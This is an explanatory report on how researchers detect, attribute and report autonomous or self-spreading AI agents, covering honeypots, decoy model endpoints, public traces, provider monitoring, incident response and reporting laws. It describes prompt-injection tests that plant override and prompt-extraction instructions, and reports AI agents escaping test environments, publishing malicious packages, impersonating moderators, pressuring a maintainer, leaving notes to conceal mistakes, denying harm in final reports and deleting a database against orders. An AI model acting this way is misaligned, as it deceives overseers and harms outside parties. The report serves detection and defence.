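Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), which draws on data from more than 625,000 customers, concludes that outside the laboratory AI mainly helps attackers carry out familiar operations faster. It found limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. This favours detecting attacks by their behaviour. But the data include only what Sophos' products and investigators found, so an attack unlike any they knew could be missing.

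## How do researchers search for AI agents on the internet?

Researchers set decoys for AI agents and search public websites and records for traces of them. Companies that sell access to models can also examine the requests their customers send. These methods have found criminals' AI tools and a few agents of unknown origin, but no confirmed self-replicating AI. They work best on agents that attack strangers' machines indiscriminately, write in public, or depend on somebody else's model.

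### Decoys that test the visitor

A honeypot is a decoy system that researchers leave open to attack so they can study the attackers. Most visitors are simple scripts that guess passwords. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes a honeypot that also tests whether a visitor is a language model. Reworr and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which later ran the replication study.

The test uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a language model will read. A language model reads the server's replies to work out its next command and may mistake a planted instruction for one from its operator, while a password-guessing script ignores it. Reworr and Volkov planted instructions in the message that greets new connections, in the output of common commands and in some of the server's files. If a visitor obeys one, the decoy sends a prompt asking it to reveal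 its initial instructions.

The researchers first tested the method on their own agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents always followed instructions presented as an important message. One type of agent obeyed a direct order to ignore previous instructions 82% of the time, while another obeyed it 6% of the time. Attempts to make the agents reveal their original instructions succeeded 40% of the time.

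A human hacker might also read the message and obey it, so Reworr and Volkov measure how fast the visitor replies. Their agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Ordinary bots took 0.67 seconds on average, so a fast reply can rule out a person but not a script. They call a visitor a potential AI agent if it obeys a planted instruction, and a confirmed one if it also replies quickly.

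In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. One of the eight often paused for more than ten seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 interactions, with 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones.

That is one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions, not per 1.2 million attackers, because one attacker can interact many times. A single address made 156,368 of the attempts. The 14 potential agents came from seven addresses. Two of those addresses, which account for six of the 14, differ only in the last digit and may well belong to the same operator.

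These counts also predate the agent incidents of 2026, and the test may miss newer agents. Reworr and Volkov set the time limit using a model that answers at once, whereas many newer models reason at length before they act. A model as slow as the one Zhou and Freeman ran on television boxes would take 51 seconds to write a 20-token command, so the decoy would classify it as human. A model trained to disregard planted instructions would look like an ordinary bot.

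If Palisade's decoys caught no agents, that would be weak evidence that none exist. The decoys used ten of the roughly 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so an agent that tried a million addresses at random would have a 0.23% chance of reaching one. Agents that choose targets from search engines for exposed servers are more likely to find the decoys, because Palisade listed them there. Catching none for a long time would suggest that few agents attack servers on those search engines, though the test would miss any agents that resisted it.

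Other researchers have adapted the idea to websites. A summary on daily.dev describes a decoy site with planted instructions that logged 58 requests in 19 minutes from one visitor. The visitor switched between several tools and extracted fake login details from hidden comments in the page's code. The visitor used Tor, which hides where traffic comes from, so it could have been another researcher's agent.

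### Decoys that pose as a model

An agent that uses somebody else's model has to send its instructions to that model. Researchers can therefore set up a decoy that looks like an unprotected model and read the instructions that agents send to it.

Symantec caught its best-known example this way in the summer of 2026. Its decoy received the complete working instructions of an attack agent, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent was to look for new targets, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency miners. Its operators called this unsupervised mode "Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, and press reports have used the name for the whole agent. A day later, the decoy received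 a request from a different address to decode a script that installs mining software, apparently on servers that handle video from cameras.

Skynet resembles the design in which a small program on one machine uses a model on another. Symantec thinks Skynet's tools for finding more open models and leaked keys were meant to keep it going, with "each compromise capable of funding the next", as quoted in TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. If this worked as intended, the operators would never have to pay for inference. But press accounts of the instructions mention miners and a botnet, not a step in which the agent installs itself on a new machine, so Skynet may be an AI that spreads ordinary malware rather than copies of itself.

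Nobody has shown that it succeeded at that either. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, in *Infosecurity Magazine*, reports that the decoy did not execute the attacker's tools. *Вредоносный ИИ-агент научился атаковать серверы без участия человека*, on the Russian site iXBT Live, relays The Register and adds that the researchers have no evidence that the agent has been used in large-scale attacks. Symantec gives no number of victims. It counted more than 127,000 requests to the decoy in total, from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were scans for open models, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed settings files.

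Other security firms have made similar discoveries. In June 2026 Sysdig captured an attack tool that sent its full instructions with every request, which let the firm reconstruct how the whole tool worked. On 20 March Zenity Labs received a 140,000-character prompt from someone running Strix, an AI agent for security testing. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the target was a working French auction site. The prompt told the agent to keep the name Strix out of its requests to the target, so the site's owner might have seen only an ordinary attack, even though Zenity could tell from the prompt that an AI agent was involved.

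This kind of decoy attracts scanners well, because a scanner tries every open model it can find, but it is less likely to catch an agent that needs only one model. According to Infobae, the security firms SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. About half could carry out actions as well as write text. If an agent picked one of these servers at random and stayed with it, ten decoys among the 175,000 would catch about one such agent in 17,500.

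If these decoys stopped receiving attack prompts, we could conclude that indiscriminate hijacking of open models had become rare. Agents that carry their own model have no reason to contact this kind of decoy, so we would learn nothing about them.

### Traces in public sources

Open-source intelligence means drawing conclusions from information that anyone can obtain, such as websites, company filings and internet address records. *Signals in the Noise*, a June 2026 paper from the research organisation Arcadia Impact, is the most systematic attempt to apply this method to AI systems outside human control. Bollinger and colleagues spent twelve weeks on the project and interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as AI security and digital investigation, whom they promised not to name.

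Bollinger and colleagues consider two threats. A "power-seeking agent" escapes its developer and gathers computing power or money, or copies itself. In "institutional compromise", an authorised agent goes beyond its task. They treat institutional compromise as more urgent because it needs no new capabilities. It is also harder to see from outside, because only a power-seeking agent has to obtain resources elsewhere, which could leave traces on other people's systems.

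The paper lists 12 traces and rates how feasible each is to monitor and how useful it would be:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations published by users in which an AI defies or manipulates them | High | High |
| Work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task requires | High | High |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what an AI is doing | Medium | High |
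| Unexpected outside connections, or replication across infrastructure | Low (high with a regulator's access) | High |
| Purchasing, budget and regulatory records that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Activity in public code repositories, including leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
| Security weaknesses at companies that supply AI agents | Medium | Medium |
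| Recognisable habits, such as favoured domain names or odd wording | Medium | Medium |
| Unusual chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace or for a length of time no human could manage | Medium | Low |

Replication is the most important trace for finding a self-spreading AI, but it has the lowest feasibility rating. The paper is a little inconsistent about this. It lists detecting unexpected connections and replication as one of three priorities and claims that existing open-source methods are enough to monitor all three, but its table suggests that outsiders would struggle without a regulator's help. The ratings are expert judgements, as nobody has measured how often any of these traces would reveal an agent.

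The first trace in the table has the best record so far. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had published. It identified 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 of scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals or deceives people. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period. This method depends on a user noticing something odd and posting it, so it would miss a model running on a hijacked television box without such a user.

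Some interviewees doubted that AI leaves distinctive technical traces. A software engineer thought it would be "futile" to look for differences between agents and people who use the same devices and connections. An engineer who had worked on detecting attacks recalled years of trying to flag unusual behaviour automatically and said, "we never really succeeded at that."

One of the paper's proposed signs also looks doubtful, because human attackers compete for control of machines too. Bollinger and colleagues expect a rogue agent to repair the flaw it came in through, which would lock out later intruders, and they think human attackers do nothing directly comparable. But the server where Google found exploit_agent also held scripts for removing other attackers' backdoors, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

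Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory. The German wikis have since provided a partial test, because the volunteers who searched for the agents' usernames and phrases were in effect looking for recognisable habits. The search worked, but months late, and only because the agents wrote in public. If a similar search found nothing, it would show only that agents with known habits hadn't left text on the pages searched. It wouldn't rule out an agent that spread from machine to machine without posting anything.

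### What model providers can see

Few hijacked machines could run one of the most capable AI models. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that these models require at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and that some designs require 72 or more. An agent that needs such a model will therefore usually send its requests to one of the few companies that run them.

Those companies can see a great deal, because a request has to contain whatever the model needs to choose the next step. That usually includes the agent's instructions and the results of its recent commands. A provider that reads the requests could follow an attack almost from beginning to end. It also knows which account sent them, who pays for that account, the network address they came from and how much the account uses.

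Payments are a limited clue. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens a day, at a cost of about $75. A hundred copies would cost about $7,500 a day, which a provider might notice on a new account but not on a large company's.

Account records are less informative when access is stolen, because the account is in the victim's name. In one case from Google's November 2026 threat report, a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of model requests in about 24 hours before someone revoked that access. Such high volume can expose an intruder quickly, but one that sends requests more slowly might last longer. Some providers also let business customers turn off storage of requests and answers, which leaves much less to search afterwards.

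Google, a model provider with a large security team, reported that several criminal groups and suspected Chinese spies had used ready-made AI attack tools in real intrusions. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, against companies and government bodies since at least August. But the evidence on exploit_agent came from its operator's unprotected server, not from monitoring of model requests. The agent was connected to several commercial and local models, so a single provider might have seen only part of its work.

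Providers that use only standard categories may also record an AI-run attack without distinguishing it from ordinary ones. Anthropic found that all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one of its reports fitted categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. But the catalogue has no entry for an AI that directs an attack and changes plan by itself, and Anthropic considers this behavior the distinctive feature of its most dangerous cases.

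Talos, Cisco's security research group, points out that programs such as Claude Code leave logs of prompts on the computers where they run. Investigators who get hold of such a computer can read what its user asked for, even if the AI provider kept no records.

None of this monitoring works when the model runs on the attacker's or victim's hardware. An operator can also choose a model that won't refuse unsafe requests. Bollinger and colleagues cite a study of 8,608 open-weight models that people had modified to weaken their safety training. These models had 43.1 million downloads in total and complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified versions.

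The interviewees were somewhat reassured that local models are weak. One said that models on hardware costing under $5,000 are "really not that smart". This weakness probably still rules out the most ambitious agents, but it is less reassuring about simple copying, which the smaller Qwen model in Palisade's study sometimes managed on a single data-centre processor.

A provider that searched all its stored requests and found no self-replicating agent could reasonably claim that none was making heavy use of its models. Outsiders would find it hard to rely on that claim without knowing what share of requests the provider had searched and how often its methods miss known cases. A provider can also hold evidence for months without searching it, as Anthropic did with evidence of its agents' break-ins during test runs.

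### Who is searching, and where

No organisation searches the whole internet for AI agents. Palisade's decoy covered ten addresses. Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* describes a larger network of decoy agents and AI services that the firm set up to study attackers over time. TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* reports that GreyNoise, a company that monitors malicious internet traffic, recorded about 91,000 attack sessions against a fake AI system between October 2025 and January 2026.

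The security firms mostly want to know who is attacking AI services, which isn't quite the same as looking for self-replicating agents. Model providers probably search more continuously, but each can examine only its own customers' requests. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring body independent of AI developers. They think steady funding from outside the industry would be the most useful step towards it.

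All these decoys sit on the public internet and can only detect agents that contact them, so they can't reveal one that moves between computers behind a company's firewall or between devices on a home network. They also imitate servers, websites and AI services rather than household devices such as television boxes. Security researchers run conventional decoys that imitate household devices, and an AI that attacked one would leave a record. But without a test like Palisade's, the researchers might mistake the attack for another botnet's.

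## Where do incident response and reporting fall short?

Incident responders' main job is to get systems working again, and they can often do that without finding out what was controlling the intruder. They could therefore remove an AI without anyone learning that it was one. Reporting rules do little to help. The new AI laws require developers to report, but developers may know nothing about a copy running on somebody else's machine. The victims who could find that copy mostly don't have to report that they suspect an AI.

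### How an AI cause gets lost

Responders detect an intrusion, triage it (decide how serious it is and who should handle it), contain it, remove it, investigate it and report it. They can miss an AI cause or fail to record it at any of these stages.

Many household devices and much network equipment can't run endpoint detection, so an intrusion there may never be investigated. Even on well-run systems, the right log may be missing. In June 2023 the US State Department noticed that hackers linked to China were reading its staff's email in Microsoft's cloud. The hackers had got into mailboxes at 22 organisations in all. The department noticed because it had paid for a detailed log of which messages were opened and had written its own alarm for it. Microsoft charged extra for the log, so many of its customers didn't have it.

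An analyst with hundreds of alarms to triage will usually pick the nearest familiar explanation, as the wiki moderator did with spam. That label determines who sees the case next, and a case labeled as spam or a suspected cryptocurrency miner is not sent to an AI specialist.

Knowing that an AI was involved doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure. OpenAI knew that its own agents had written the wiki posts, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, it handled only the Hugging Face breach as a conventional security incident. It put the wiki case in a category with no deadline for telling anyone.

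Containing and removing a threat can destroy the evidence. In September 2020 the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint list of common mistakes in handling incidents. The list included changing affected systems before saving the data on them, failing to keep important logs, and fixing symptoms without finding the cause.

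The Mirai malware infected household devices and ran only in memory, so an owner who restarted an infected camera removed the malware along with most of the evidence. If the owner left the factory password in place, another infected device could reinfect the camera within minutes. An AI agent's working text, which would show what it was trying to do, might also exist only in memory. Its weights would probably survive a restart but not a disk wipe.

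Responders who do investigate may find that the logs have expired. The hackers in the Microsoft case used a stolen company key to forge their access, and a US government review board found in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how they had got it. Microsoft suspected that the theft dated from 2021 but no longer had the logs to check. A small firm that keeps its logs for 90 days is likely to have even more trouble tracing an intrusion.

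An agent's own notes are a poor substitute for logs. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model repeatedly left itself instructions to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour, including "Be transparent only if asked" (quoted in Forlini).

The last chance to recognise an AI comes when victims share what they found, but they rarely do. None of the Indian organisations that AI agents entered had detected the access, so they had nothing to share. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the cloud companies and model providers that can see an agent's traces aren't watching for AI risks. Some volunteers do watch, but Axios reported that they could only read the agents' posts and couldn't tell who was running them.

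### Replaying an incident to find its cause

When the original evidence is gone, an investigator can try to recreate the incident. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, ROGUE-AI, that does this for reported AI agent incidents. It rebuilds each incident offline with invented data and tests whether the reported cause produces the harm.

In one of their examples, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, although the customer had told it to change nothing. The report blamed the use of one database for both development work and the live website. In the rebuilt version, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the software's tests wipes 1,206 live records. A control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half the sessions with the shared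 database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

The effect of the blamed cause is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard present) − P(harm, with the hazard removed)

A program checks the files and databases afterwards to decide whether harm occurred, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. Across 108 replications, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

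Wang and colleagues report reproducing the harm in 89% of 108 replications, but that figure is a bit generous. The five current models reproduced it in 57 (53%). Another 23 replications worked only with older or weaker models, and 16 more worked after the team changed the setup, for example by giving the agent more time or adding a product detail that the report had left out.

In the replication of the Australian Medicare incident, the models used a login that the browser had saved to enter the restricted part of a simulated portal in 14 of 15 sessions. They entered it in none of the 30 control sessions. The real incident could have happened this way, but confirming that would require the real logs.

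The team also recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. The agents' configuration file mentioned a shared message board that nobody had told them to use. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for help, the first after 62 seconds. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 posted. Forbidding the agents to message each other didn't help much, as 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted.

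The break-out that followed depended on flaws in OpenAI's infrastructure, so an offline test couldn't recreate it. Attempts to recreate three other incidents in which agents left their test environment also failed, because nothing in the task gave the models a reason to leave. ROGUE-AI is therefore least effective on the incidents that most resemble self-spreading.

Incident reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions, the harness, the earlier conversation or the output the agent read just before it did harm. Asking the agent doesn't supply these details. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm. The smaller of OpenAI's two models did the same in 18 of 49.

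Reports can also wrongly blame an AI. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 incident records after checking better sources, usually to fix a wrong number, date or model name. One headline said that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

All these replications start from a public report that already names an AI agent, so a case filed as spam or ordinary crime would never enter the catalogue.

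### What responders assume about an intruder

Organisations mostly wrote their response plans for human intruders, and they tend to assume that the intruder has a motive. A motive helps responders guess the intruder's next target. Someone who wants a ransom will probably look for backups, and a spy will look for email. Guessing from motive still works when a criminal directs an AI agent, but it doesn't work well when nobody directs the agent. Staff at Hugging Face, for example, would have struggled to guess from their own logs that the intruder was trying to do well in a test at another company.

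Of the 72 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The team excluded incidents in which the agent's owner was malicious, so the count doesn't show that most AI intrusions are accidents. Still, many harmful incidents have no criminal to look for, and so no ransom note to alert the victim.

Responders also tend to treat an incident as one organisation's problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's test incidents in which this was far from true. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the real internet. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Each owner could have cleaned their own machine and learned nothing about the other 14. When software copies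 itself, a clean network at one organisation is very weak evidence that the incident is over.

The third assumption is that an incident ends once responders close the way in. This already failed with ordinary worms such as Conficker. Its later versions also guessed passwords and travelled on USB drives, so a company could patch the Windows flaw and still have the worm. But analysts could take one copy apart and list the ways it spread, and that list applied to every copy of that version. There is no such list for an agent that improvises, like the Toronto worm.

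The Institute, an American think tank, tested how well an AI laboratory would respond to losing control of a model. In April and June 2025 it ran tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

An exercise like this can reveal gaps in people's plans, but not how quickly they would act in a real emergency. Events in 2026 fit the conclusion, though. The Institute for Security and Technology found that the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had three things in common: some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The exercises also made the problem easier, because everyone in the room knew that the emergency involved an AI and whose it was, which a hospital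 or a small firm wouldn't know.

### Removal without recognition

A defender could reasonably reply that it doesn't matter what the intruder was, as long as it is gone. Disconnecting a machine cuts off an AI intruder just as it would a human one. Wiping the disk deletes the agent, and changing the passwords locks out whoever stole them.

Some of the 2026 cases support this view. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer spotted the attempt and refused the code, which was the right response whether or not the contributor was a person.

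According to Fried and Sabin, many security experts also think basic controls could have prevented many of the year's incidents. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, partly agreed. He blamed both weak controls and models that improved faster than the company had expected.

Ordinary incident response can stop an outbreak that nobody has recognised if it removes copies quickly enough. For example, if each copy sets up one new copy every five days and responders remove copies after three days on average, each copy leaves an average of 0.6 successors and the outbreak dies out.

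Suppose 1% of copies land on neglected devices and run for a year. The average lifetime rises to 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 365, or about 6.6 days, and each copy leaves 1.3 successors. The outbreak grows even though responders still remove 99% of copies within days. The neglected share would have to fall below about 0.55% to stop it.

These numbers are invented, and an AI running on a cheap television box would probably copy itself more slowly than one on a server. But they show why good incident response at well-run organisations may not be enough.

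Removal also fails when the source is still running elsewhere. Deleting posts on the German wiki didn't stop the agents, because they were running at OpenAI.

So the counter-view is largely right about the machine the responder is handling. Recognizing such an incident mainly helps everyone else. For example, Hugging Face's disclosure prompted searches that uncovered several other incidents.

### Who has to report, and how fast

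California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report within 15 days of discovery, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings.

The definition is narrow and covers four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. The third kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes such a catastrophe materially more likely. An AI that quietly copied itself across a thousand home devices would probably meet none of these conditions.

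The law also covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token of training text, a model with 9 billion weights would need about 1,850 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The largest training sets developers have described contain tens of trillions of tokens. Models small enough to run on household devices therefore fall far below the threshold.

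New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that developers must report when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while California's duty applies only when one definitely has. New York's law therefore better suits cases where the AI cause is still uncertain. But the suspected event must still be a critical safety incident, and lawmakers agreed to rewrite the act largely in line with California's wording.

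The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. Developers who sign the code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the incident is enough. The code explicitly counts a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control as a serious cybersecurity breach, which is the closest these rules come to covering self-replication.

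OpenAI has signed the code, but The Next Web argues that the wiki activity didn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. OpenAI still reported the activity to the European Commission, so a developer may report a case that the rules don't clearly cover, but it isn't required to.

US rules for critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, instead apply to the victim. Under a 2022 law, operators must tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened. The duty starts only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency moved its target date for that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

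| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Is suspicion enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yes, a reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | Developer that signed | AI Office and national authorities | 5 days for a serious breach, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, a reasonable likelihood |
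| US critical-infrastructure law (once the final rule takes effect) | Victim | CISA | 72 hours | Yes, and the cause need not be an AI |

Only the victim's duty to report would apply if nobody suspected an AI. It would also produce a record that an investigator could consult later. But it covers only serious incidents at certain organisations, so a strange program running for a month on an idle server probably wouldn't qualify. Someone who finds an AI on a home device has no duty to tell anyone.

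Victims can report voluntarily. California law requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers, and New York's law has a similar provision. A technician who suspected an AI could therefore send in the evidence, but only if she knew the office existed and hadn't already wiped the disk.

Even a prompt report may not help other victims. CounselStack lists the contents of a California report as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The list doesn't include indicators of compromise, which other organisations would need to search their own systems. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, although Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the state may share them with the federal government and other agencies. European reports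 go to the authorities too. There are good reasons to keep reports secret while a flaw is unfixed, but each victim then depends on an official to notice that another case looks similar.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI published its promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September, eleven days after it acknowledged the wiki incident. The framework sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose cases of misalignment. Any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether it is ready to publish, needs a minor investigation or needs a larger one. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation.

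OpenAI's larger investigations have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. This track handles complex cases, especially ones that affect outsiders. OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have gone there, Varghese reported for Reuters in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*. The cases that matter most to other organisations therefore have no deadline. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if it does so routinely.

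The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case. Under the framework, an employee who thinks colleagues have wrongly decided against disclosure can take the matter to senior leaders, but not to anyone outside the company.

The first six reports included cases of a model searching public code for other people's access keys and of agents uploading a workbook to public websites despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI said the six were an initial set and not a full account of the cases it knew about. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* adds that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after others made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public collection of software packages.

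OpenAI has kept using the framework's approach. It disclosed another incident in October, as Ghaffary reported, and more in November. It also says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all disclosed similar incidents months after they happened.

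Faster publication would shorten only part of these delays. OpenAI's deadlines can't help until an employee notices and flags a case, and the wallet incident was in the company's logs for 91 days before anyone did.

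## Could investigators tell that an AI was responsible, and whose?

Investigators can often show that an AI probably took part in an incident, but they usually need records from other organisations to say who ran it. Outsiders tied the German wiki posts to OpenAI using public evidence, which was plentiful because the agents wrote in public and some named the company. OpenAI then confirmed the link. An open-weight model running on hijacked machines would leave much less evidence.

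### Four questions about responsibility

Security analysts often describe an intrusion using the Diamond Model, whose four corners are the adversary, the adversary's tools and methods, the infrastructure used, and the victim. Bollinger and colleagues applied it to AI agents and believe they were the first to formally profile a non-human intruder this way. When the intruder is an AI, identifying the adversary means asking who built the model, who ran it and who wanted the result, since these may be different people.

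| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did software choose the steps, or did a person? | The commands and their timing; the text the model read and wrote | The victim has the commands; the operator or model provider has the text |
| Which model was it? | Style of text and code; requests to a provider; a weights file on the machine | Victim, model provider |
| Who ran it? | Network addresses, accounts, payments | Cloud host, model provider |
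| Did the operator intend it? | The agent's instructions; what the operator did after finding out | Operator, sometimes the model provider |

In each of the test incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, one company had developed the model, hosted it and run the agents, so it could answer all four questions from its own records. After a criminal attack, the evidence may be split between a victim, a cloud host and a model provider in three countries. The victim can ask the other two for their records but generally needs a court or the police to compel them to share anything.

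A person and an AI may also both have had a part in choosing the steps. After Wikipedia banned an AI agent, the agent wrote publicly about the experience, seemingly on its own initiative. Gizmodo reports that its owner later said he "might have suggested" it, which readers couldn't have known from the posts alone. According to Gizmodo, many posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, follow the same pattern.

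### Clues that software was choosing the steps

Seetharaman and Satter reported that the wiki researchers thought they were looking at AI agents partly because of the speed of the edits. The busiest week had 13,000 edits, or about 77 an hour, day and night. One person couldn't keep that up, but a simple script could. Bollinger and colleagues give this kind of clue a low value because it is easy to mimic.

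Working hours are similarly weak evidence. Analysts sometimes guess a hacking group's country from when it is active, and steady activity around the clock suggests software. But a team working in shifts could also be active around the clock, and an agent that somebody starts each morning and stops each evening would look like a person working office hours.

Commands newly written for each target are better evidence of an AI. An ordinary script repeats the same commands, while an AI agent can read an error message and adjust its next command. A skilled person can do that too, so this evidence is most useful when the intruder is also fast. An intruder that responds sensibly to unexpected messages within a second or two is probably neither a person nor a simple script. Decoys that test for language models rely on the same idea.

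Even this combination doesn't show who chose the target or approved the important steps. Code in a model's style probably came from a model, but a person may have decided to use it, since many people ask models to write code and then run it themselves.

Models make some mistakes that people rarely make, such as inventing a password or a software package and then trying to use it. However, a person who pastes in a model's answer without checking it will repeat the model's mistake.

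The people Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had more confidence in excessive thoroughness as a sign of AI, and the wiki agents showed it. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents compressed parts of a large dataset on American colleges and stored them across several wiki pages, apparently to help answer test questions. A keen hobbyist might do something similar, but probably not on somebody else's wiki.

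Names are the easiest clue to fake, since anyone can open an account called "OpenAIResearcher". Conventional attackers have faked much subtler evidence. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a forged detail copied from North Korean malware. Kaspersky noticed that the detail didn't match the rest of the file, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. AI agents can also pose as people, as the wiki agents did when they impersonated the site's moderators.

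### The evidence that tied the wiki posts to OpenAI

About half the names on the wiki suggested OpenAI, and an impostor could easily have chosen such names. But some names also contained dates that didn't fit, such as "OAIResearchMar26", although the agents didn't start posting until May. Von Arx and colleagues explain that each agent had apparently been told it was running on a different, randomly chosen date. It's hard to see why an impostor would include such dates.

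The posts also described an unusual kind of test. Each agent usually got five questions, with plenty of time for the first. In one example, the agent then waited about 43 minutes and had roughly a minute to answer a follow-up question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. The researchers couldn't find a public test that matched this format. It looks like an exercise that an AI developer would set, but it doesn't indicate which developer.

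The network addresses narrowed the search. Of roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki, 98.5% came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI and many other organisations use. If a fifth of cloud customers would have posted from Azure, and OpenAI's agents almost certainly would have, the addresses multiply the odds that the source was OpenAI rather than some other cloud customer by about five, which is useful but far from conclusive. The large number of edits adds little, because any customer that rents its machines from Azure would send nearly all its edits from there.

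Another set of addresses was more revealing. Within minutes of an edit, the same page was usually read by ChatGPT-User, a tool OpenAI's models use to open web pages. OpenAI publishes the tool's addresses, and the researchers counted 380,901 requests from them in June alone. An impostor can't send traffic directly from those addresses, so the requests are strong evidence that OpenAI's models were involved.

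They are weaker evidence that OpenAI was running the agents. The researchers acknowledge that an outside customer could have rented Azure machines and used OpenAI's models on them. The researchers think this unlikely because the activity involved more than 3,700 agent names over six weeks, which would have been expensive. They also argue that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked at least one of the agents' attacks on the wiki. The cost argument seems stronger, since safeguards sometimes fail.

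Next, from 21 June, visitors using 13 addresses registered to OpenAI browsed the wiki in a way that looked human. The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because the activity from them was similar, but this link is less certain. One version of the report describes the visitors as OpenAI employees, while the version dated 4 September calls the addresses "OpenAI-related". The second description is safer because an address registry lists the organisation an address is registered to, not the person using it.

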